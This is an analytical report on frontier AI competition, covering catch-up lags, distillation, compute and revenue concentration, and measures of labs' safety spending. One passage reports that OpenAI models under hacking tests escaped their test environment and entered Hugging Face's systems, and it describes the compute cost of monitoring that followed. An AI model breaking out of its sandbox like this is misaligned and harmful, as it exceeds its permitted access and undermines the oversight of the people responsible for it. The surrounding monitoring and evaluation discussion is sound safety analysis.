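In the best-known case of catch-up, OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, on 20 January 2025. Raschka's lag for R1 is the 130 days between these two releases.

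R1 had caught up with o1-preview, but on the ECI it was still behind the full o1, which OpenAI had released in December. In Epoch AI's scores for Chinese and American models, R1's May 2025 update is 2.4 points above the January version, and in Epoch's May 2026 data the update is 0.6 points below o1. DeepSeek therefore drew roughly level with the full o1 after almost six months. By then OpenAI had released o3, which scored about 5 points higher.

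Chinese developers took more than nine months to match o3, compared with four months for R1, so R1 alone is not a reliable guide to how long copying a breakthrough takes. No Chinese model had matched o3 in Epoch's data up to December 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in late January 2026, 286 days after o3, scores one point above it in the May 2026 data.

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform) to train R1, while OpenAI used perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ to train o1. The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and used little compute for the additional training. Epoch also thinks that many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated.

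Besides copying others, DeepSeek developed methods of its own, including GRPO, which trains a model by trial and error using less compute. After it released R1, several Chinese companies followed its example and began to publish their weights. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, named DeepSeek as a reason for changing course.

### What makes catching up cheaper

Copying methods is the most obvious way to catch up. Researchers read each other's papers, gossip and change jobs, and they can sometimes work out a method from what a finished product does. Knowing that something is possible may also help, because a lab can then commit to an approach it would otherwise have considered a gamble. In Epoch AI's example from outside the race, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its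 release.

Epoch AI supposes that a follower who learned a closed model's methods on release day would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B were both less than three months behind at release. If Epoch's supposition is about right, their developers must have been working on similar methods before the leading model came out.

Staff movement gives followers limited help. Some researchers leave leading labs for smaller ones, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI, but others move the other way, and the leading labs pay more. Leaders can also study whatever an open-weight developer publishes.

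A more one-sided mechanism is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, MiniMax alone had more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that these exchanges could have produced 100 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1.

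Distillation works less well the smaller the receiving model is. R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, while versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on DeepSeek's outputs scored 62.1 percent with 32 billion parameters and 33.8 percent with 1.5 billion. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in general use. Reasoning ability usually also requires large-scale trial-and-error training, which a developer can't get from someone else's answers. A lab can prevent distillation of its best model by keeping it private.

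Reaching a given score also takes less training compute than it used to. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 148.2. xAI's Grok 4, released half a year earlier, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 86 times as much, and scored 147.4. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so GPT-5 is a better comparison. It used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored 1.8 points more. The compute estimates for both American models are speculative.

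The last mechanism is that a follower may be able to skip much of the leader's exploration. Most of a lab's research compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, 9.6 percent of it on the final training runs of its released models. If a follower could learn from the leader which ideas work and then pay only for the final run, it would need about a tenth of the money.

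When MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong, their accounts allowed Denain and Wu to make the same calculation for these two followers. Final runs took 22.6 percent of research compute at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The theory predicts a higher share at a follower than at a leader, since a follower explores less. MiniMax's share fits, but it falls to about 12 percent without its video models, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. With three companies and wide error bars, Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. The accounts do show that both followers still use a lot of compute for exploration.

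Epoch AI judges that distillation can make up for a several-fold disadvantage in compute, but that all the mechanisms together probably can't make up for a tenfold one. This would explain a lag that stays roughly constant as long as the ratio of compute does. It would also mean that the lag should grow if American labs pull further ahead in data centres. Epoch thinks this could happen in the next two or three years, but that smuggled or rented chips, and later Chinese-made ones, could work against it.

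### Matching without overtaking

Copying and distillation can bring a follower to where the leader has been, but getting past the leader takes new ideas or more compute. Followers should therefore match old records often and rarely set new ones, and this has happened on broad indices. Every model that has held the ECI record since 2023 is American and closed. The only open-weight model to draw level was Llama 3.1 405B, which roughly matched the leader for seven weeks in the summer of 2024. It was also unusual in its compute, because Meta trained it with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as or more than the leaders were using at the time.

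Anthropic and Google have both taken the record from OpenAI, so followers with large budgets can overtake the leader. The claim that followers do not overtake therefore covers only developers with far less compute, and a race model that applies it to every lab in second place would be wrong.

It also fails for some narrow abilities. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. One week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the same model far behind at hacking. Across 41 software vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never developed an exploit that let it run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable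 models did so for 20 on average. On the simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, although it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

Front-end coding was probably easier to catch up on, since anyone can see a good web page and use it as an example. But a follower that is strong in one field and weak in another may also have chosen to put more compute into the first, in which case its lag in each field reflects priorities as much as speed.

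### Two ranges for the lag

In general ability, the best open-weight or Chinese model has usually been three to ten months behind the best public model. A lag of four to eight months is most likely, and private benchmarks point to the upper end. The lag has been as short as zero and as long as 14 months, but neither extreme lasted. A race model fails this test if it predicts that followers with a tenth of the leader's compute steadily fall further behind or regularly take the lead. It doesn't fail if it predicts that the lag grows or shrinks by a month or two a year, because the data can't yet rule that out.

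The range is wider for specialised abilities, with followers slightly ahead in front-end coding and about ten months behind in hacking. In Epoch AI's test of reasoning about furniture assembly, they are about seven months behind. Most race models give each lab a single level of capability, so these models should be tested only against the range for general capability. The specialised range is a test for models in which labs choose which abilities to pursue or one dangerous ability determines the risk.

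## Company and compute data: which firms stay at the frontier

Three groups of firms in frontier AI differ in size and have changed at different speeds: those that have led, those close behind the leader, and those that earn most of the revenue. People often describe frontier AI as a contest among a small, stable set of firms, which blurs these groups.

### Membership under two rules

We can use Epoch AI's scores up to 13 August 2026 to list the leaders and the firms close behind them on any date. In the table below, a firm has led if one of its public models has held the top ECI score at any time since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. A firm is near the frontier if its best public model scores at least as high as the world's best public model did six months earlier.

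| Date | Has held the top score | Within six months of the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| End of 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek, Microsoft, xAI |
| End of 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
| 13 August 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Moonshot |

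The leaders had not changed by November 2026, when the top two models came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot probably stayed near the frontier too, because by Raschka's count its Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind at release.

The overlap between two lists is the number of firms on both divided by the number on at least one. For firms that have held the top score, the overlap between successive rows is 50, 67 and 100 percent. For firms within six months of the frontier, it is 17, 50 and 60 percent.

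The record-holders look stable partly because a firm can never leave a list of past leaders. If we count only the firms that held the record during each calendar year, OpenAI appears every year from 2023 to 2026, joined by Anthropic in 2024 and 2026 and by Google in 2025. Of the firms that held the record in either of two consecutive years, the share that held it in both is one half for 2023–2024 and one third for each later pair.

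### Counting every day

Year-end lists also depend on when models happen to be released. On 15 October 2025, six labs were within six months of the frontier, but on 16 October only OpenAI was. OpenAI had released o3 on 16 April, so from 16 October the other labs had to match o3 instead of the weaker model before it. Anthropic missed by 0.13 of a point and xAI by 0.15. Google qualified again on 18 November and Anthropic on 24 November, when they released new models.

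A daily count avoids this problem. The number of labs within six months of the frontier ranged from one to seven between 14 May 2024, when a third lab first qualified, and 13 August 2026. It was between three and six on about four days in five. OpenAI qualified on every day, Anthropic on 95 percent of days and Google on 86 percent. xAI qualified on 42 percent of days, Alibaba on 37 percent, and Meta and DeepSeek on 23 percent each. Microsoft, Mistral AI, Moonshot and Z.ai each qualified on 11 percent of days or fewer.

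The large gap between Google and xAI is the best evidence for a stable core of three firms. But even these three have to keep releasing better models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first of the 147 models Epoch AI tracked when it came out in November 2025, and it now ranks 55th of 240 (Epoch AI, *Gemini 3 Pro*). OpenAI took the record from Google in December 2025, so Google fell outside the six-month limit in June 2026. It got back within the limit on 13 August with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

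Many firms outside the core are so close to the limit that measurement error determines whether they count. xAI missed the limit by 0.07 points in August 2026. Epoch treated scores within one point as equal when it compared Chinese and American models. With that tolerance, the near-frontier group in the table's four rows would have one, seven, four and six members instead of one, six, three and five.

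Another index produces a different list. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six labs with a model above 50 on its Intelligence Index on 17 July 2026 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, xAI, Z.ai and Meta), up from two in early June. On the same day, the six-month rule on the ECI gave three labs: Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot. The two counts use different cutoffs, so they needn't agree, but neither included Google. Anthropic has had weak periods too. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) named OpenAI, Google and xAI as the labs in front.

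Harder tests can reduce the number of firms that appear to be at the frontier. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists results on sudo L7, a set of 60 coding tasks that require an agent to choose an architecture and notice hidden risks. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored between 31 and 51 percent in late 2026, while the best models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Google scored 16 or 17 percent. This is one test of one skill, but the gap is consistent with Epoch AI's suspicion, described earlier, that benchmark tuning makes some followers look closer to the frontier than they are.

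### Entries and exits

Allowing firms to be up to a year behind makes it easier to see which ones entered and left the group. Nine firms qualified at the end of 2024, eight at the end of 2025 and ten in August 2026. During 2025, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI dropped out, while Moonshot and Z.ai joined. By August 2026, Meta had returned, Thinking Machines, a new company, had narrowly qualified, and no firm had dropped out.

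xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, is the clearest case of a new American firm catching up. Its Grok-2 was about three months behind the frontier in December 2024, and Grok 4 was 12 weeks behind in July 2025. The company, by then part of SpaceX, fell to about seven months behind with Grok 4.5 in July 2026 and was still just over six months behind in August. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), xAI also agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

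Meta fell behind the frontier and then partly caught up. Llama 3.1 405B was about a month behind when Meta released it in July 2024, but Llama 4 was almost seven months behind on its release in April 2025. In mid-2025 Meta set up a new AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers very large pay packages and promised them industry-leading compute. Meta released no model that Epoch scored for a year after Llama 4, so by the end of 2025 its best public model was more than 15 months behind. Muse Spark cut the lag to under five months in April 2026, and Muse Spark 1.2 was about six months behind in August.

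Mistral AI has not recovered in the same way. Its best model was three and a half months behind in July 2024, and Mistral Medium 3.5 was 16 months behind in April 2026. Microsoft was near the frontier because of Phi-4, a small research model from December 2024, and no Microsoft model has scored higher on Epoch's list since.

Some firms exited when larger companies hired away their key staff, which benchmark data don't record. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders of Inflection AI and most of its staff, and in June Amazon hired several of the founders of Adept. Both start-ups continued to exist without many of the people who had built their models. Neither has a model in Epoch's scores, so the counts above omit both exits and probably understate turnover among smaller firms.

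Most entrants since 2024 have been Chinese. At the end of 2023, Epoch's highest-scoring Chinese model was Yi-34B from 01.AI, at 117, and DeepSeek's best was at 96. By August 2026, Moonshot had reached 157.3, Alibaba 156.4, DeepSeek 155.2 and Z.ai 152.0. The last 01.AI model with a score dates from March 2024. Caixin Global (2025) reported that several start-ups once known as China's "AI Tigers" had stopped building foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. Zhipu AI, which now trades as Z.ai, kept building them despite losing 2.36 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million in the first half of 2025.

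More recent labs have raised a lot of money without getting near the frontier. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, scored 150.2 on the ECI in July 2026, about nine months behind the frontier. It looked much further behind on the Intelligence Index. According to the forecasting firm FutureSearch, its best two models scored 25 and 26 there in October, against 54 to 58 for the top five. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, had raised $1.1 billion and released nothing, and AMI Labs had raised $1.03 billion and had no public model.

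### Compute and spending

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of the five best-equipped labs was using in December 2025. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The last column gives the share of days each lab was within six months of the frontier, from the daily count above.

| Lab | Compute, December 2025 | 90 percent interval | Days near the frontier |
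|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 100% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 86% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 95% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 23% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 42% |

The three labs that have led also have the most compute, although the intervals are wide enough that Meta might have had more than Anthropic. Google and Meta own far more chips than the table shows, but they also use them to serve cloud customers and recommend posts and advertisements, and outsiders can only guess at the split.

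Epoch estimates that the five labs at the top of this table together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent. The two companies' share may be growing. If it started at 20 percent and grew by a third each year, it would reach about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent after five. Epoch presents this as a naive illustration, and the projection would fail if chipmakers could not keep up.

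Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At an annual rate, that is about 90 times the $433 million it spent in 2023. It is also about as much as the company's total expenses for 2025, including staff, which Epoch AI puts at about $9.7 billion.

The Chinese firms that publish accounts are much smaller. MiniMax spent $314 million in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $312 million in the first half. At those rates, Anthropic was spending about 23 times as much as MiniMax and 16 times as much as Z.ai. These ratios are approximate because Epoch's Anthropic figures come from press reports of the company's projections, while the Chinese figures come from stock-market listing filings.

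### Revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of the money that goes to companies building frontier models. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined revenue at an annual rate of $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion in January and $2.1 billion at the start of 2024. As of the latest reports, from late 2025 or 2026, no other company that mainly develops models had reached $1 billion. Epoch also found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

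Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion three months later, overtaking OpenAI's. By the end of July it had reportedly reached $65 billion, while OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion. Part of this gap comes from accounting, because Anthropic books the whole price when a customer buys through a cloud provider, while OpenAI books only its own share.

Google doesn't appear in these comparisons because its income from models is hard to separate from the rest of its business. Epoch AI's *AI companies* database mainly covers companies that sell little besides AI. It relies on company statements and press reports, and Epoch warns that individual figures may be wrong. The revenue data therefore support the claim that two specialist firms are far ahead of other specialists, but not that they earn more from AI than Google does.

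Usage is less concentrated than revenue. Fortune (2026) reported that at one point in mid-July 2026, Chinese companies made all of the top five and six of the top ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. OpenRouter is a skewed sample, since most Claude users buy it elsewhere. Still, low prices can win a firm many users without much revenue.

### Do rising costs keep the number small?

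The usual explanation for the small number of firms is that research and training are fixed costs, which a lab pays once however many customers it serves. If all customers together pay labs M a year more than it costs to serve them, and staying at the frontier costs each lab F a year, then at most M/F labs can break even.

Rough figures for 2026 suggest about three firms. You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI industry had revenue of about $175 billion a year in June. If 40 percent of that was left after the cost of serving customers, as Anthropic expected for its own business in 2025, M would be $70 billion. Anthropic's compute spending is close to $40 billion a year, and about 60 percent of its compute went to research in 2025, so F would be about $24 billion. These inputs come from different years, and the $175 billion includes companies that don't train models, so the true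 number could easily be two. It could also be higher for a while, because investors will cover losses. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the largest labs are planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits.

This argument doesn't easily explain followers such as Z.ai, which was spending about a sixteenth as much as Anthropic in 2025. In June 2026 it released GLM-5.2, which was seven months behind the frontier on the ECI. In August, Moonshot and Alibaba were both within six months of the frontier. The DeepSeek and Moonshot training runs described earlier used about a tenth as much compute as those of the American models they were trying to match. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese-made chips, which the analyst Paul Triolo told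 Fortune would have been inconceivable in October 2022.

High spending doesn't guarantee a place at the frontier either. At the end of 2025, Meta was using about a million H100-equivalents, but its best public model was more than 15 months behind. Much of that compute was new, though, and Muse Spark followed in April. The leaders also don't rank in order of compute. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, written around the start of the year, ranked Anthropic first of five labs on model quality and last on both compute and data. Epoch's later estimate puts Anthropic third on compute, ahead of Meta and xAI, so FutureSearch probably exaggerated the contrast. Even so, Anthropic matched or beat Google with less compute.

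The two sides are partly talking about different groups of firms, the leaders and those six to twelve months behind. No firm has taken the ECI record on a small budget, and Epoch AI considers compute the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, so fixed costs plausibly explain why there are few leaders. They explain much less about which firms are in the second group, because copying and distillation make that position far cheaper to reach. Talent might also limit the number of leaders. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs, but paying that much also takes a large budget.

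### Numbers for testing a model

Three firms have held the top score since March 2023, with one or two holding it in any calendar year. One firm took the top score for the first time in 2024, another did in 2025, and none had in 2026 by early December. A race model matches this pattern if it produces two to four firms that alternate in the lead and adds a new leader less than about once a year.

A race model should usually have three to six firms within six months of the leader, with turnover among them. Since the end of 2024, about two firms have entered the group up to a year behind the leader each year, and zero to three have left. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stayed throughout, so the model's turnover should be mainly among the firms behind them.

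Revenue is the most concentrated of the three. Two specialist firms have earned far more than the others since at least 2025, and they swapped places in 2026. Revenue data can test only those models in which labs sell products during the race.

A model does not fit this fact if it predicts that one firm drives out all its rivals within four years, or that ten or more firms regularly share the lead. A model that fixes the number of labs in advance can match the count only by assumption, and it does not explain entry or exit.

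## Company disclosures and research counts: how much goes to safety

Most race models let each developer choose how careful to be. The safety share, the fraction of a developer's compute, spending, staff or publications that goes to safety work, is the closest thing to a measure of that choice. These four versions can differ widely for the same company. The most direct figure is for compute. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that safety research took about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development (R&D) between 13 and 20 July.

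### One week at Anthropic

The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much of the company's research is done by AI and how well people oversee its AI agents. Anthropic reported compute partly because outsiders can check it, calling it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic also published its methods so that other labs could make the same measurements.

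Anthropic's estimate that 6 percent of its R&D compute goes to safety leaves out work that improves both safety and capabilities, the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It also leaves out the compute that runs Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are programs that check for misuse of its AI models. Anthropic therefore calls the estimate conservative. R&D compute excludes the chips that answer customers' requests.

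Anthropic's second figure, about 12 percent, covers only the R&D that AI systems carry out. The difference may reflect the company's point that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. A few very large training runs can dominate total R&D compute.

For the same reason, safety's share of compute is a poor guide to how many people work on it. Suppose one researcher in five at a lab works on safety and uses a quarter as much compute as a capabilities researcher. Safety would then have 20 percent of the researchers but 0.05/(0.05 + 0.8), or about 6 percent, of the research compute. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its researchers are split this way, but 6 percent of compute is compatible with a fairly large safety staff.

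### From research compute to all compute

To convert Anthropic's figure into a share of all compute, we multiply it by the fraction of compute that goes to R&D. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented but plausible split for a lab today: 19 percent for serving customers, 4 percent for safeguard classifiers, 64 percent for capabilities R&D, 4 percent for other R&D and 7 percent idle. Under this split, R&D is 68 percent of compute, so Anthropic's 6 percent of R&D is 4.1 percent of all compute.

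The blog version of the proposal (Larsen and Dean, 2026) adds a second example, in which a lab has deliberately moved compute away from capabilities. Customers get 51 percent of compute, and R&D of both kinds gets 30 percent. If we use only the 30 percent figure, to represent a lab that uses far more compute for customers than for R&D, Anthropic's 6 percent of R&D compute becomes 1.8 percent of all compute.

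The higher result is probably closer. About 60 percent of Anthropic's compute went to research in 2025, which would make the share 3.6 percent. But the company's annualized revenue rose about sevenfold between the end of 2025 and July 2026, so customers may now use a larger part of its compute. A range of 2 to 4 percent seems reasonable.

Dean and Larsen's first example can't serve as a second measurement, because they may have taken its ratio from Anthropic's figure. In the example, non-capabilities R&D makes up 4 of the 68 points of R&D, or 5.9 percent, which is almost exactly Anthropic's figure.

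At Anthropic's spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, even 2 to 4 percent of compute would cost roughly $200 million to $400 million over three months, comparable to Z.ai's total spending in the first half of 2025.

The same conversion applies to safety shares in models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) keeps the three uses of compute from the earlier paper on the September accord, so the safety share in both models is a share of all compute. In the earlier paper, safety gets 5 percent of compute and capability research gets about 50 percent, so safety's share of research compute is 5/55, or about 9 percent.

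### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that new monitoring of its riskiest work adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers. In *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, Constantin (2026) traces the change to two events. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code. In August an unreleased model, Astra, did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the company's highest cyber risk level.

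It would be a mistake to set this 20 percent beside Anthropic's 6 percent and conclude that OpenAI spends three times as much on safety. The 20 percent applies only to the work that the monitoring covers. If that work is a fraction c of the compute OpenAI would otherwise use, monitoring takes this share of the new total:

monitoring share = 0.2c / (1 + 0.2c)

"The riskiest work" could mean all of the compute, a quarter of it, or a tenth, so monitoring's share could be 16.7, 4.8, or 2 percent, respectively.

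Monitoring also differs from research in that it catches bad behaviour in the systems running now, while research produces knowledge that can make later systems safer. The cost of monitoring rises with use, even if nobody learns anything new. Anthropic also does monitoring, and in August its real-time system handled over a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about 0.002 percent of them.

A modeller might still want the overhead figure, because precautions slow a team down in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and monitoring that uses compute has roughly the same effect. In Gan's model, safety is research that lowers later risk, so Anthropic's number is the better comparison.

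OpenAI also stopped reinforcement-learning training (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Pauses like these can change the share of compute that goes to safety without any change in safety work. If a lab that spends 6 percent of its research compute on safety cut its total by a third, all of it from capabilities work, the share would rise to 9 percent. Starting a huge training run would lower the share. Anthropic's figure covers a single week, so it could be some way above or below the company's yearly average.

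### A promise and a target

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher, led the team.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received the compute it was promised and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

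The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because the 20 percent applied only to OpenAI's compute as of July 2023. If the company's compute tripled every year, the promised amount would be under 7 percent of the total a year later and about 2 percent after two years. The wording left unclear how OpenAI would spread the compute over the four years. Fortune's report is still evidence against treating a lab's stated intention as data on what it allocates.

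In a May 2024 Science paper, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. Their denominator is close to Anthropic's, but they meant money rather than compute and included a wider range of work. On compute alone, Anthropic would have to raise its safety share more than fivefold to reach a third. If it did this by adding compute without cutting capability research, it would need almost eight times its current safety compute (47 units instead of 6, alongside the existing 94).

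*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a forum post, proposes a smaller target. It bases the 25 percent on nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of capital costs at the low end. The frontier is at 174 ECI points and rising 14 points a year, so the target would apply from early 2029. The nuclear comparison is loose because a power station's capital costs don't indicate how much a lab needs to spend on safety research.

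### Counting what labs publish

Anyone can count a company's publications, and the counts go back years. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, rounded each probability to yes or no, and fitted a curve for each company to show how the share of safety work changed over time.

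Anthropic's safety share fell over the years, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly from a lower level. Finke concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI might rank about equally on recent output alone. The companies' 90 percent confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap.

The samples are small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year. If half of a year's six posts were about safety, the 90 percent margin of error on that year's share would be about 34 percentage points either way. Finke's fitted curves reduce the noise by using data from neighbouring years, but each year still has only about six posts of its own.

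Readers of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, the version posted on a discussion forum, found two biases that lower particular labs' safety shares. Anthropic puts many safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program didn't cover, so its share is too low and some of the decline in that share may be an artefact. DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its share relative to labs that work mostly on chatbots.

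Labs also keep most of their capabilities research secret, which creates a larger bias that affects all three. Suppose 6 percent of a lab's projects are about safety, and the lab publishes half of those but only one in twenty of the others. Out of 100 projects, it publishes 3 on safety and 4.7 on other subjects, so 39 percent of its publications are about safety. One commenter argued that public data can't answer the question at all, because the relevant figure is safety's share of work on frontier language models, and labs publish little of that work.

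Finke considered only three companies, partly because others, such as xAI, Meta and the large Chinese developers, don't keep such convenient collections of their research. Finke describes a common view in the AI safety community that Anthropic devotes the most resources to safety, followed by Google DeepMind and OpenAI, then Meta and xAI, and finally Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. This ranking is an impression about reputations, but if it is right, 6 percent is near the top of the range for frontier labs, and the typical lab devotes a smaller share to safety.

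### Counting conference papers

A much larger count covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 at the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Based on titles and abstracts, a language model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety.

| Year | Safety papers out of all accepted | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 of 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 of 4,998 | 1.0% |
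| 2023 | 101 of 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 of 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 of 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 of 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2025 share is almost the same as Anthropic's 6 percent, but only by coincidence, because the two figures measure quite different things. Many of the researchers who submit to these conferences work at universities and have never worked for a frontier lab. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text the counters could retrieve, 150 had a verified link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with five of nine in 2019. Over the whole period, OpenAI researchers appear on 74 safety papers and Anthropic researchers on 51, a small part of the total.

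The conference share is therefore evidence that interest in safety research has grown quickly since ChatGPT, but very weak evidence about how labs divide their budgets. It also counts a paper that took a week on one chip the same as one that took months on thousands. Leaving out blog posts, preprints and workshop papers, where much safety work appears, pushes the share down. But the count can also overstate safety work, because authors have a reason to call their papers safety research when the topic is fashionable, and the classifier saw only titles and abstracts.

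### Counting staff

Counting staff avoids the problem that safety research uses less compute than training. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Fortune that about 16 people there were still working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), down from about 30. OpenAI then had more than a thousand employees, so this would be under 2 percent of staff.

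That percentage probably understates the share of staff working on safety, because Kokotajlo's number covers only those concerned with long-term risks and omits people who worked on misuse, content rules or the safety of existing products. The denominator includes sales, legal and other staff who do no research. The figure is also one former employee's estimate, made after he left, and is more than two years old. The share of researchers who work on safety, under an agreed definition of that work, would be much more informative.

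### What counts as safety work

The share of work that goes to safety is hard to measure, mainly because a lot of work improves both safety and the product. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate an AI model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. Safety researchers helped develop this method, which makes chatbots less likely to help with dangerous requests and more pleasant and useful to customers. A lab could reasonably count this work as safety, capabilities or both.

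Labs have a commercial reason to prefer safety work that also improves the product, because it earns back some of its cost. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI companies invest too little in safety R&D because its up-front costs are large, its benefits spill over to others, and the companies are racing for market share. If Trout is right, we would expect labs to do a lot of this dual-purpose work and little safety-only work. A measure that counts only safety-only work would then be low even at a lab that cared a great deal about safety.

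Proposals to limit capabilities research nonetheless deliberately define it broadly. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, think it is much better to count harmless work as capabilities than to miss work that speeds up AI progress, because companies would relabel their projects to get around a limit. They note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities, which would make every lab's safety share zero. They prefer a narrower definition so that labs can spend compute on safety. Dean and Larsen similarly count work that advances both safety and capabilities as capabilities.

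Anthropic's 6 percent figure excludes dual-purpose work, so the effect of counting that work depends on how much of it there is. If it used a tenth of the other 94 percent of Anthropic's research compute, the safety share would rise to 15 percent. If it used 30 percent of that remainder, the share would be 34 percent, and Anthropic would already meet the one-third target on compute without changing what it does.

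The conference data have the same problem to a lesser degree. Alignment training, which includes dual-purpose methods, accounts for 457 of the 2,328 safety papers. Excluding those papers lowers the eight-year safety share from 4.2 to 3.4 percent. A compute-based share would probably shift more, since dual-purpose training runs can be large.

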